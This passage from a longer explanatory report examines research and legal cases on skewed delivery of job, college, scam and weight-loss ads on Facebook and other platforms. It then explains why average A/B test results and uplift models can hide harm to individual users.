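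The finding that LinkedIn showed no gender gap is less certain than the finding that Facebook did. LinkedIn doesn't report viewers' gender, so the researchers inferred it from the viewers' county, which LinkedIn hid for 31% to 43% of the showings they examined. For the sales ads, that left roughly 330 showings per ad, too few to detect a gap smaller than about 7 or 8 percentage points. The audit also counted how many times each ad was shown rather than how many people saw it, so some people may have been counted more than once.

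Employers can have an ad shown to as many people as possible rather than to likely applicants. When Imana and colleagues did this on Facebook, the gaps shrank in all three job categories, but seven of the nine comparisons were still significant. Choosing to show an ad to likely applicants may therefore make the skew worse, but that choice doesn't cause all of it.

### College ads

In the United States, for-profit colleges have a history of aiming their marketing at racial minorities. Their students are 25% Black, compared with 14% at public colleges. Several studies have found that people who attend for-profit colleges earn less and default on loans more often than comparable students elsewhere. Seeing more of these ads may therefore be a disadvantage, whereas most of the job ad audits were about people seeing too few.

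*Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) paired three for-profit colleges with three public ones. All six offered online degrees, and most admitted nearly everyone who applied. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $50 budget and targeted an audience with 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters. The first ads used neutral pictures of a campus or logo. Later ads used pictures from the colleges' real ads, which mostly showed Black students at the for-profit colleges and white students at the public ones.

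The table shows how many percentage points larger the Black share of the audience was for the for-profit college. Each cell has two results because the researchers repeated every test with the areas swapped.

| For-profit college | Public college | Neutral pictures | Real ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strayer | Colorado State | 6 and 7 | 10 and 11 |
| American InterContinental | Fort Hays State | 3 and 2 | 12 and 13 |
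| Monroe | Arizona State | 4 and 5 | 9 and 12 |

All but one of the 12 gaps were statistically significant. With neutral pictures, the gaps were much smaller than those for lumber and taxi jobs, as you would expect when two ads look nearly the same. The real ads show how an advertiser's choices can combine with the platform's. A college that puts a Black student in its picture may not intend to exclude anyone, but Meta's system seems to use the picture as a clue about who should see the ad.

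The team also advertised three for-profit colleges that had faced legal action over deceptive marketing. In one run, the audience for DeVry University's ad was 52% Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State's. The gap was about 5 points for one of the other two colleges. For the other, it was only 1 or 2 points, which could be chance.

Meta's system for correcting ad delivery, which grew out of a 2022 settlement with the US government, covers housing, job and credit ads but not education ads.

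### Is the skew still there?

Global Witness, a campaign group, ran the best-known tests of job ads outside the United States. It tested Facebook job ads in the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and South Africa, and shared the findings with CNN in 2023, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. Facebook showed ads for mechanics mostly to men and ads for preschool teachers mostly to women. In Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026), a lawyer who later used the results says the original ads were for real jobs and had gender-neutral pictures and wording. But mechanics and teachers need different qualifications, so these tests are closer to the 2019 audit than to the stricter one from 2021.

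More recent work concentrates on correcting skew. Imana and colleagues tested Meta's correction system in 2025, and *Into the Unknown* (2026) considers how to reduce skew when a platform lacks demographic data about some users. The latest ads in the paired audits ran in April 2024, so the audits are good evidence that skew lasted at least five years after researchers first demonstrated it, but weak evidence about Meta's newer and larger ad models. Those models can use much more of each person's history, so they may rely less on crude group averages, but they may also be better at detecting clues about race and gender.

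### Does the skew reflect what people want?

Facebook has said it aims to show people the ads "most pertinent to them", and sometimes the benefit is obvious. When Ali and colleagues advertised lists of the year's best albums, the audience was 45% white for a general list, 80% for country music and 13% for hip-hop. A larger share of each ad's viewers probably liked the music than if Facebook had picked them at random. If men are more interested in lumber jobs, the same argument could apply to ads for those jobs.

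The audits rule out several other explanations for the skew in job ads:

- Targeting, time of day and rival bids can't explain the differences within a pair, because they were the same for both ads.
- Viewers' reactions to the ad can't explain the results with hidden pictures. In another test, Ali and colleagues swapped the pictures on two ads after six and a half hours. The audiences reversed within an hour, although men and women clicked at much the same rates as before.
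- Different qualifications are an unlikely explanation for the 2021 results on Facebook.

But none of this shows that men and women, or Black and white people, are equally interested in the paired ads. Perhaps more women drive for Instacart because more women want to, in which case Facebook's prediction could be accurate. Imana and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with colleges, since people may prefer one they've heard of or one where their relatives studied. Settling the question would require showing both ads to men and women at random and comparing how many respond. Meta could run this test, but outside auditors can't, because Meta controls who sees the ads.

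Interest can't be the whole explanation, though. In the budget experiment, the share of women among viewers changed even though the ad and the target audience stayed the same. The 2021 audit also found skew when ads were set to reach as many people as possible, a setting that doesn't ask Facebook to look for the most interested users.

Even if 0.8% is the right average for women in the warehouse example, it can be wrong for an individual woman. A woman who has driven a forklift for years might have a 3% chance of clicking, making the ad worth $0.30, but a platform that assigns her the average for women won't show it to her. Better predictions about individuals would help both her and a white hip-hop fan.

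Even an accurate prediction may not justify the skew. Much of the data about who responds to which jobs comes from a labour market where women had less chance to enter some trades. Imana and colleagues argue that a platform shouldn't use such patterns to decide who hears about a job, even if doing so brings in more clicks. An employer who only wants to fill a vacancy cheaply may disagree, but one who wants the best applicant also loses if the forklift driver never hears about the job.

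### From a missed ad to a lost job

These audits all measured views, and sometimes clicks. They didn't track who applied for a job, rented a flat or enrolled at a college, so they can't show how many opportunities anyone lost.

A single job ad that is shown to more men than women probably loses few applications from women. Suppose 10,000 people see the ad, 1% of them click and one in 20 of those who click applies. If the audience is 60% men instead of 50%, 1,000 fewer women see the ad, which means about ten fewer clicks and half an application fewer from women. Some of the women who miss the ad will find the job on an ordinary job site. No one has measured the total effect across many thousands of campaigns that lean the same way, but it could still be large, particularly for people who aren't actively looking for work and would hear about a job only through an ad.

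The effect may be greater for housing, where the first person to reply often gets the flat. The harm from college ads depends on whether people who see more for-profit college ads choose those colleges over better ones, which is also unknown.

### Rulings in the Netherlands and France

Early legal rules dealt with targeting. Facebook stopped advertisers from choosing the age, gender or postcode of people who see housing, job and credit ads, first in the United States and later in Canada and the European Union. Ali and colleagues point out that such limits do nothing about skew in delivery. They may make that skew matter more in practice, because an advertiser who has to target a broad audience leaves the platform more choice over who sees the ad.

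Two European bodies have since ruled on ad delivery itself, after complaints that grew out of the Global Witness tests. The first was the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. As MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* explains, Global Witness and the Dutch women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann asked the institute whether Meta's Irish subsidiary, which runs Facebook's ads in Europe, had indirectly discriminated by gender and age. A practice is indirectly discriminatory if it looks neutral but puts one group at a disadvantage without good reason.

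In February 2025, the institute found that Facebook discriminated by gender in showing job ads to Dutch users. It found no discrimination by age, although the complainants had reported that some ads went more to certain age groups. Meta argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, told Anadolu Ajansı that Meta also acknowledged at the hearing that its system uses gender, along with age, interests and location, to choose who sees which ads. If that account is right, the system used gender itself, not just other data that correlates with it.

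The decision isn't legally binding, but KVIA reports that a court would have to consider the institute's findings if the case went further, and that the Dutch data protection regulator could impose fines.

France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des Droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. NDTV's *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, a Reuters story, reports that the watchdog found indirect discrimination based on sex, recommended that Meta make its job ads non-discriminatory, and gave the company three months to say how. Meta replied that it disagreed with the decision and was assessing its options. The deadline passed in January 2026. Anadolu Ajansı's report on both cases that October mentioned no change to Meta's delivery system and no court action to enforce either decision.

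Both rulings are from 2025 but are based on older tests. They show how the authorities judge skewed delivery, but provide no new evidence that the skew continues.

### The American case over college ads

In February 2025, the Equal Rights Center, an American civil rights group, sued Meta in Washington, DC. It alleges that Meta steers for-profit college ads towards Black users and public college ads towards white users, the pattern that Imana and colleagues reported a year earlier. It also alleges that Meta misled Black users by telling them it chose ads based on relevance and value.

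Meta asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that it wasn't responsible because the colleges had written the ads. It relied on Section 230, an American law that generally protects websites from liability for what other people publish on them. Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia rejected this argument in her July 2025 *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*. She reasoned that the alleged harm came from Meta's own choice of who saw the ads, not from their content. If other courts agree, platforms will find it harder to avoid responsibility for how they deliver ads by arguing that advertisers wrote them.

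Meta also argued that the Equal Rights Center had not properly alleged either intentional discrimination or an unjustified unequal effect. The judge found that the group had done enough at this stage by linking a specific practice to a specific disparity. She had to assume the allegations were true, so the order doesn't establish that Meta discriminated against anyone.

Meta's strongest argument on harm was that there were "zero factual allegations about how many Black users in the District" had received the ads, let alone gone to a for-profit college and done worse as a result. The Superior Court of the District of Columbia did not accept this as a reason to stop the case early, but it may matter later because the published audits can't supply those numbers either.

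The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc* as ongoing. If the case continues, Meta may have to hand over records that outside auditors have never had, such as its predicted and actual click rates for Black and white users. Those records could show whether its predictions were accurate.

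## Why scam and harmful ads reach some people far more than others

People can lose out by seeing too many ads of one kind as well as too few, and scam ads are the clearest example of too many. Ad systems can concentrate them on the people most likely to fall for them, because the systems treat every click as a sign of interest, whether someone clicked on a fake investment ad by accident, out of curiosity or because they badly need money.

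Suppose a fraudster bids $2 a click for a fake investment ad, and the best rival ad is always worth $0.05. Leaving ad quality aside, the result depends on the platform's estimate of how likely the person is to click:

- At 1%, the scam ad is worth $0.02 and loses.
- At 3%, perhaps because the person has clicked on a similar ad, it is worth $0.06 and wins.
- At 6%, after several more clicks, it is worth $0.12 and would win even if the rival ad's value doubled.

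Targeting ads for purchases instead of clicks doesn't necessarily reduce scams, since a payment to a fake shop can look like any other purchase. Hiding an ad lowers its quality score, but someone who believes a scam has no reason to hide it. A scam ad can do well for as long as it fools people, unlike the unpopular ads that last in small groups only because the platform is slow to reject them.

A low average can hide heavy exposure among some people. If 10% of the ads on a platform are scams, everyone might see one scam in every ten ads. Or 90% of people might see one in every 20, while more than half the ads shown to the other 10% are scams.

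### A three-month panel of Facebook users

Ali, Goetzen and colleagues (2023), in *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook*, measured how unevenly problematic ads reach Facebook users. They recruited 184 people and analysed data from the 132 who contributed at least 30 ads. For three months, a browser extension recorded the ads in each person's desktop Facebook feed, along with Facebook's information about how advertisers had targeted that person.

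The extension collected 88,509 different ads between November 2021 and September 2022. The researchers and two trained students sorted a random sample of 32,587 by hand. To judge whether an ad was deceptive, they visited the advertiser's website and looked for reviews. Participants also answered monthly surveys about ads they had seen, and they disliked four kinds significantly more often than neutral ads for everyday products:

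| Kind of ad | Examples | Share of sorted ads | How often participants disliked them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potentially prohibited | Tobacco, unsafe supplements | 0.8% | 50% |
| Deceptive | Scams, "guaranteed" monthly income | 1.8% | 49% |
| Clickbait | Celebrity gossip, offers that leave out key details | 3.9% | 49% |
| Sensitive | Loans, weight-loss programmes, gambling | 6.9% | 44% |
| Neutral | Everyday products and local events | 68.5% | 29% |

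The researchers call the first four kinds "problematic", but not every such ad is harmful. About half are sensitive ads, which Facebook allows under extra rules and which include ordinary savings accounts as well as expensive loans. Participants didn't object to about half of the deceptive ads in the surveys, so a platform that relies on user complaints will probably miss many scams.

Of the 132 participants, 36 received 80% of all showings of deceptive ads, while the same share of neutral ads went to 60. Some of this unevenness is because heavy users see more ads of every kind, and some is probably chance, since the sample contained only 542 deceptive ads, or about four per person.

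To allow for differences in use, Ali's team calculated what share of each person's ads was problematic. The median was 10%, but some participants saw problematic ads more than three times as often as that. The team then compared groups, while accounting for gender, age, race, ethnicity and education:

- For people born before 1980, the problematic share was 5.1 percentage points higher than for younger people. This included 1.1 points more deceptive ads and 1.7 points more clickbait.
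- Black participants saw 1.3 points more clickbait than white participants.
- Women saw 6.4 points fewer problematic ads than other participants, mainly because they saw fewer financial ads.

In the model, about 0.8% of the ads that younger white men without a degree see are deceptive. Being older adds 1.1 percentage points, which would more than double that rate.

### Advertiser or platform?

Advertisers caused some of the age gap, because those running deceptive, clickbait and financial ads included older people in their target audiences more often than advertisers of neutral products did. But advertisers also left Facebook much of the choice of who saw their ads. The median clickbait ad had a potential audience of 168 million people, compared with 118 million for neutral ads.

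To isolate the platform's part, the researchers looked at the roughly one-fifth of ads whose advertisers had kept the default audience of all American adults. Older participants still saw 7.7 points more problematic ads, including 4.1 points more clickbait. This is good evidence that Facebook's ad delivery adds to the age gap. Facebook may have predicted more clicks from older people, but scammers might also reach them more often if other advertisers bid less for their attention, and the researchers had no data on budgets.

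The evidence about race and ethnicity is weaker. Among ads with the default audience, Hispanic participants saw 2.8 points more deceptive ads, but there was no clear difference across all ads. That result comes from only 16 Hispanic participants and is one of 36 estimates in the same analysis, a few of which could look significant by chance. Black participants saw more clickbait, which Ali and his co-authors attribute to advertisers because the difference was not significant among ads with the default audience. But the estimate for those ads was only slightly smaller, at 1.1 points instead of 1.3, and less precise, so Facebook may have contributed just as much.

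The panel covered only people who used Facebook on a computer for at least ten minutes a day without an ad blocker, so the pattern may not hold on phones. The data are also older than Meta's current ad models. They include the ads people saw but not which ones they clicked on, so the study can't test whether clicking on scam ads leads to more of them.

### Meta's own estimates

Internal Meta documents provide more direct evidence of that loop. Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz described them in a November 2025 article, reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. According to the documents, people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them because Meta's system tries to match ads to each person's interests. The article doesn't give a figure for how many more.

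It does give several figures for the scale of the problem, which are easy to confuse:

- In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of its revenue that year, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. This includes illegal gambling, sexual services and dubious health products.
- Meta put its revenue from "higher risk" scam ads, which show clear signs of fraud, at about $7 billion a year.
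- It estimated that its platforms showed people 15 billion of these higher-risk ads a day.

It would therefore be wrong to say that scams alone brought in 10% of Meta's revenue. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that even the broader estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, and that the company had later arrived at a lower number, which he declined to give. Spread across the more than 3 billion people who use Meta's apps each day, the 15 billion figure works out at fewer than five scam ads per person per day, but someone who keeps clicking on them could see far more.

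### When Meta bans an advertiser

Meta bans an advertiser only if its automated systems estimate at least a 95% chance that the advertiser is committing fraud. If ten advertisers each have a 90% chance of being fraudsters, then on average nine of them are, but all ten can keep advertising. A lower threshold would stop more fraud but would also ban more honest firms. Small firms with unusual products might be at particular risk if they are harder for Meta's systems to classify.

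Uncertainty doesn't explain all of Meta's leniency. A small advertiser had to receive at least eight flags for promoting financial fraud before Meta blocked it, and some big spenders could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. In early 2025, the team that vets suspicious advertisers was not supposed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million over six months. Stone said this figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

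Advertisers who seem suspicious but fall below the 95% threshold have to pay more to win an auction. Stone said that tests of these "penalty bids" showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. But a penalty may do least for the people who need it most. Suppose it halves the value of the fake investment ad, and the rival ad is still worth $0.05:

| Estimated click rate | Value without penalty | Value with penalty | Does the scam still win? |
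|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.02 | $0.01 | No, it lost anyway |
| 3% | $0.06 | $0.03 | No |
| 6% | $0.12 | $0.06 | Yes |

The penalty reduces the total number of scam ads and protects people who have clicked once. It does not protect people who click often, and they receive a larger share of the scam ads that remain.

Meta says it fights scams aggressively. Stone said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025. Those are signs of real effort, but user reports are an imperfect measure because people who believe a scam don't report it.

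Meta's experience with Chinese advertisers suggests it can reduce scams quickly when it chooses to. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut the share of Chinese ad revenue that came from scams and other banned content from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team had always been temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

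### Action in Europe

On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on how online platforms handle illegal content and other risks. It reported that millions of scam ads had generated billions of impressions in the EU (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission also said that Meta didn't properly assess the risk, did too little to detect fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk, and gave users poor tools for reporting them.

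These findings are preliminary, and Meta can still respond. It told the Associated Press that it "firmly" rejected them and said it had taken down 159 million ads over the past year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue, which would be over $12 billion based on Meta's 2025 revenue of more than $200 billion. In the documents that Reuters saw, Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, much less than it earned from scam ads, but a fine near the legal maximum would exceed those earnings.

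The Commission wants Meta to verify its advertisers' identities, make reporting easier and exchange warnings with banks, among other steps. These would reduce the number of scams that get onto the platform, but none of the listed steps deals specifically with who sees the scams that still get through.

*Meta faces up to 250,000 euro fine per fake Finanzfluss ad* (Rijo, 2026) describes a German ruling on fake investment ads that used the name and face of Thomas Kehl, co-founder of the financial education brand Finanzfluss. Meta argued that it was a neutral host, which under the Digital Services Act isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about. On 16 September 2026, the Frankfurt Regional Court rejected this argument because Meta's ad auction and feed algorithms give it control over what people see. An American judge used similar reasoning in the college ads case.

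The court ordered Meta to stop distributing the fakes or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and to compensate Kehl and his company. The judgment isn't final and protects only one person and one brand. It also requires Meta to disclose how many views each fake received and how much Meta earned from it. This disclosure would be unusually detailed, but total views can't show whether a few people saw the same scam again and again.

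### Lawful ads that harm some people

An ad can be legal, honest and useful to many people, and still harm others. In *The Distressing Ads That Persist* (2022), Gak, Olojo and Salehi interviewed 21 people with histories of disordered eating, dieting or shame about their bodies. Most came from online groups about intuitive eating, which rejects diets and encourages people to eat according to their hunger. Participants said weight-loss ads lowered their self-esteem and made them more anxious about food. One said a personalised quiz in an ad had led her to start intermittent fasting.

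Clicks are an especially poor guide to whether weight-loss ads benefit people with anorexia. People with anorexia often value their symptoms, which makes recovery harder and may also make them more likely to click on these ads. Old data can add to the problem. A 25-year-old woman believed the ads she saw were still based partly on what she had done online at 15, when her eating disorder was at its worst.

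Some participants thought they were shown diet ads because of their interest in intuitive eating, since both topics involve words such as "diet" and "nutrition". If they were right, the system mistook a small group of users for part of a much larger group with nearly the opposite taste. A more accurate model could tell the two groups apart, but it might also get better at finding people who can't resist a weight-loss ad, so accuracy alone wouldn't solve the problem.

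The interviews give good evidence of how these ads can hurt people, but not of how often they do. The participants came mostly from groups that already discussed the harm of diet ads, and they could only guess why they had seen particular ads. The same caution applies to a survey by the British eating disorder charity Beat. In its *Recovery in a disordered world*, 64% of 182 people with experience of eating disorders felt that harmful ads had targeted them personally.

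### What user controls achieve

In January 2022, Facebook stopped letting advertisers target people by health condition and several other sensitive categories, according to The Markup's *Facebook Says It’s Dropped “Sensitive” Ad Targeting Categories* (2022). Facebook also has a "See less" setting for topics such as parenting and weight control. The setting stops advertisers from targeting a person by their interest in the topic. Facebook promises that the person will see fewer ads on the topic, but says some related ads may still appear.

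Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, tested the "See less" setting with 201 Facebook users. They asked a randomly chosen half to select it for either parenting or weight control. Each person shared eight ads beforehand, seven right afterwards and seven about a week later. The table shows the average share of ads related to the topic, with partly related ads counting as half.

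| Topic | Group | Before | A week after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parenting | Chose "See less" | 16.3% | 13.9% |
| | Did not | 13.0% | 19.1% |
| Weight control | Chose "See less" | 3.8% | 11.4% |
| | Did not | 2.9% | 16.1% |

Weight-control ads increased in both groups, probably in part because the researchers had asked participants who saw no related ads to visit the websites of companies such as WeightWatchers. These visits imitated someone who keeps browsing a topic after asking to see less of it.

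For both topics, people who chose "See less" ended up with over a quarter fewer related ads than those who didn't. Because the differences were not statistically significant, Castleman and Korolova conclude that the setting is ineffective. That conclusion is a little too strong, since the study may have been too small to confirm a moderate effect. But someone recovering from an eating disorder may need the ads to go away completely, and the setting clearly doesn't do that.

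The setting may also work less well for people who resemble a topic's usual audience. Among those who chose "See less" for parenting, related ads rose slightly for women aged 25 to 45 and fell sharply for everyone else. The evidence for this difference is weak, and no similar difference appeared for weight control. If the difference is real, a woman of that age who has lost a pregnancy would have more trouble avoiding baby ads than people outside that group.

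In an earlier case study, the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon followed one Facebook user, a woman with anxiety about her health. According to EDRi, a European network of such groups, changing her ad settings had no apparent effect on the ads that distressed her most, which were about the health of unborn babies and infants. One person's experience can't show how common the problem is, but it shows that the settings can fail someone who needs them.

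A likely reason is that these controls mostly limit targeting by advertisers, while the platform now makes more of the choices about who sees an ad. An advertiser that accepts the automatic settings never has to select an interest in dieting, so blocking that interest has little effect. Castleman and Korolova suggest this explanation, but their experiment didn't test it. They also found that most of Facebook's explanations for the related ads people saw after the change gave only general details, such as age and country, so users had nothing to switch off.

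A control could instead act on delivery, by lowering the value of weight-loss ads in auctions for anyone who has asked not to see them. Meta could presumably recognise most of these ads, since the 2019 test with nearly transparent pictures indicated that Facebook's software classifies what ads contain. Meta wouldn't need to work out who has an eating disorder. But the control would help only people who find it, and some people in the middle of an illness may not want to use it.

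Nobody should have to opt out of being targeted by scams. Ali and colleagues propose that platforms stop optimising the delivery of problematic ads, so that ads that get past moderation don't go to the people most likely to respond. Meta already estimates how likely each advertiser is to be a fraudster. For suspicious advertisers, it could replace each person's estimated click rate with the average. If the average is 1%, the fake investment ad would be worth only $0.02 in the auction for any user, and would lose even for people who click often. A beekeeping firm that Meta wrongly suspected would also suffer, because it depends on individual predictions to find its few customers, but less than if Meta banned it.

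## What average test results hide about individuals

Before Meta changed how it values suspicious ads, it would probably try the change on some of its users. Online platforms regularly make such decisions with a randomised test, also called an A/B test. The platform assigns users by chance to the current version or a new one, then compares outcomes such as clicks, purchases or how many people come back. The difference is the average treatment effect:

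average treatment effect = average outcome with the change − average outcome without it

Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a clear difference in their results is good evidence that the change caused it. If the average improves, the platform typically adopts the change for everyone.

*Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) describes a very large test on a platform where people search for apps to install. Starting in September 2023, the platform showed each user a fixed number of ads per search, from one to six, for 66 days. About 5 million users made more than 26 million searches in that time. A test this large can detect very small differences between averages. But each user saw only one number of ads during those 66 days, so even this test can't show how many people would have been better off with a different number.

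### How many people could be worse off

Suppose a music service gives a new recommender to 100,000 listeners and keeps the old one for another 100,000. Afterwards, 52% of listeners with the new recommender say they are satisfied, compared with 50% of those with the old one. The average treatment effect is 2 percentage points, so the service adopts the new recommender.

Perhaps it pleased an extra 2% of listeners and let nobody down. But the same result could arise if it pleased 50% who disliked the old one and disappointed 48% who had been happy:

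| Listeners who would be satisfied | If nobody loses | If as many as possible lose |
|---|---|---|
| With either recommender | 50% | 2% |
| Only with the old one | 0% | 48% |
| Only with the new one | 2% | 50% |
| With neither | 48% | 0% |

In both columns, 50% of listeners are satisfied with the old recommender and 52% with the new one, so the test can't distinguish between the columns. Surveying more listeners wouldn't help, because each of them would still have used only one recommender. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) proves that even unlimited data of this kind can't determine the exact share of people who are worse off with the new version, except in special cases, such as when everyone who gets one of the versions has the same outcome.

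The data can still set limits. If p₀ is the share satisfied without the change and p₁ the share satisfied with it, then:

smallest possible share worse off = max(0, p₀ − p₁)

largest possible share worse off = min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

If the share of satisfied people falls by 5 percentage points, at least 5% of people must be worse off. People can only be worse off if they would be satisfied without the change and dissatisfied with it, so the share who are worse off can't be larger than either of those groups. In the example, 50% are satisfied without the change and 48% are dissatisfied with it, so at most 48% can be worse off.

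The true figure is probably well below 48% for most changes. A new button colour is unlikely to annoy half of a service's users, though a new recommender could plausibly please some listeners and annoy many others. Some people will also be worse off by chance, for example because the new recommender suggested a bad album on the day of the survey.

A service could let each listener try both recommenders, one after the other. That would give better evidence about individuals, but the first recommender can change how a listener responds to the second. For example, a listener who discovers lute music in the first week may want different albums in the next. This method also wouldn't work for outcomes that happen only once, such as cancelling a subscription.

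### Using what is known about people

The limits become tighter if the company knows something about its users. Kallus applies the two formulas separately to people with the same recorded characteristics, such as age or listening history, and then averages the results. Suppose the music service can identify niche listeners, who make up 10% of its users:

| Listeners | Satisfied with old | Satisfied with new | Smallest share worse off | Largest share worse off |
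|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream (90%) | 50% | 55% | 0% | 45% |
| Niche (10%) | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Everyone | 50% | 52% | 2.5% | 45.5% |

The overall averages are the same as before, but the service now knows that the new recommender made at least a quarter of niche listeners worse off. The upper limit hardly changes, because being a mainstream listener is only weakly related to being satisfied.

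Characteristics that predict satisfaction well give a much narrower range for the share of users who could be worse off. Suppose instead that satisfaction rises from 95% to 97% in one half of users and from 5% to 7% in the other. The average still rises from 50% to 52%, but at most 4% of users can be worse off. In a simulation by Kallus, the possible range for this share narrowed from 0–50% to exactly 25% as the characteristics became better predictors.

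Kallus also applied the method to an experiment in France, where unemployed people received standard benefits, counselling from a public agency or counselling from a private company. On average, slightly more people found work within six months with public counselling than with private. A government might therefore switch everyone to the public service, especially if it cost less. Without personal details, the data were consistent with nobody losing from this switch. Once Kallus included details recorded before the programme began, the lower limit on the share of people who would lose rose above zero, so there must have been some people who would find work with private counselling but not with public.

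This method can show that some people end up worse off, but not which ones. Kallus suggests starting with the groups whose average outcome gets worse. The results also apply only to the kinds of people who took part in the experiment, which is a problem for people a platform rarely records.

### Uplift models

Instead of giving everyone the same version, a company can estimate who benefits from a change and give it only to them. Marketers call the tools for this uplift models. They estimate the average treatment effect for people with the same characteristics, x:

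uplift(x) = average outcome with the change for people like x − average outcome without it for people like x

Uplift differs from the estimated action rate in an ad auction. A beekeeper who was going to buy a smoker anyway may be very likely to buy one after seeing an ad, but the ad's uplift is zero.

The simplest uplift model predicts the outcome with and without the change and subtracts one from the other. Kallus notes that this approach can hide the effect, which is often small compared with the other differences between people. Specialised methods estimate the effect directly. The causal forest, for example, repeatedly divides people into groups that respond differently to the change.

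In the table above, an uplift model would give mainstream listeners the new recommender and let niche listeners keep the old one. Treating the groups differently would raise overall satisfaction from 52% to 54.5%. But the model still relies on averages within each group. Up to a quarter of niche listeners might be satisfied only with the new recommender, which they would not get. Across all listeners, Kallus's formula for the best possible policy gives an upper limit of 43% on the share who get the version that suits them less well, though the true share could be zero.

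Estimates are also least precise for rare types of people because, as in the paired-ad audits, chance matters more in small samples. With 100,000 listeners on each side of the test, the 95% margin of error for the overall result is about 0.4 percentage points. If one listener in a thousand is a lute enthusiast, there are only 100 on each side, and the margin for them is about 14 points. The test would probably miss a 10-point fall in their satisfaction. To reduce the margin to 2 points, the service would need about 4,800 lute enthusiasts on each side, or nearly 10 million listeners in the whole test.

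Many models pool data from small groups with data from similar people. This makes the estimates steadier but can hide what a small group wants, as pooled data on new ads can. However, when analysts check hundreds of small groups separately, some will seem to gain or lose just by chance.

Who gets targeted also depends on what the company chooses to measure. According to *Blind Targeting* (2025), personalised interventions have attracted a lot of attention in marketing research because they could greatly increase revenue and customer retention. A model that maximises revenue will pick out people who spend more because of an offer, whether or not they are glad they did.

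### Nine years without ads on Facebook

Experiments on whether advertising makes consumers better or worse off have the same limits. In the largest, which began in 2013, Facebook randomly chose 0.5% of its users to see no ads in their newsfeeds. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) measured how much Facebook was worth to users who saw ads and to users who did not.

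In spring 2022, researchers offered 53,083 Facebook users in 13 countries a randomly chosen sum, from $5 to $100, to stop using the site for a month. They told users that some offers would be real, and 113 people eventually left for a month and got paid. The median value of Facebook, meaning the offer that half of users would refuse, was $31.95 a month without ads and $31.04 with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

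The results are consistent with ads lowering the median value by up to about $3 a month or raising it by up to about $1.25. Three dollars is small compared with $31, but close to the $3.18 a month that Facebook earned from the average user worldwide at the time. Users with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, so the time people spend there is a poor guide to how much they value it.

This is strong evidence that ads don't greatly reduce what Facebook is worth to the typical user. It is much weaker evidence about how gains and losses vary. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in any region they compared, or when they divided users by how long they had been on Facebook and how much they used it. They didn't report results for people with uncommon tastes.

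Each participant in the study put a value on Facebook either with ads or without them, not both. Half of each group would refuse an offer of about $31, so the formula for yes-or-no outcomes applies again. Anywhere from 0 to about 50% of users might value Facebook at more than $31 only if it had no ads. A median is also poor at detecting serious harm to a few people. If ads made Facebook worthless to the small share of users who see most of the scams, the median might hardly change.

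The survey could reach only people who still used Facebook, and at most about 3% of those who saw the invitation completed it. The researchers found little evidence that ads had driven people away. Four of the seven authors worked for Meta, and another had worked there during the research. The experiment removed ads altogether, so it can't show whether personalised ads are better for users than other ads.

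### Replacing personalised ads with other people's

A smaller experiment tested personalisation separately. In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,810 American Facebook users who installed a browser extension. The extension hid most ads for some users and, for others, replaced their ads with ones Facebook had chosen for somebody else. Each group had its own randomly chosen comparison group.

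Hiding ads reduced the number people saw by 82%. Their time on Facebook rose by only about 6% over six weeks, an increase that could be due to chance in the main analysis. Replacing personalised ads sharply reduced clicks. It had no clear effect on time at first, but over 19 weeks people spent 13% less time on Facebook than the comparison group. Users therefore seem to have valued personalised ads somewhat, or at least minded them less than other people's ads. Neither change significantly affected how much money people wanted in return for giving up Facebook, though those estimates were imprecise.

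The main evidence about how the effects of replacing ads varied is that the long-term fall in time spent on Facebook was clearest among people who had used it most before the experiment. The researchers used only five yes-or-no details about people, covering age, sex, race, education and income, to measure how well ads matched them. If the extension replaced a beekeeper's ad for hive tools with a shoe ad aimed at people of the same age and income, this measure could count the shoe ad as a good match.

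In the experiment, ads made up about 13% of the average user's feed, but two-thirds of the variation in daily ad share came from lasting differences between users. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used a causal forest to predict how strongly each person would respond to fewer ads. Among users with above-average predicted sensitivity, the ad share was already almost 2 percentage points lower, which fits the theory that platforms show more ads to people who will put up with them.

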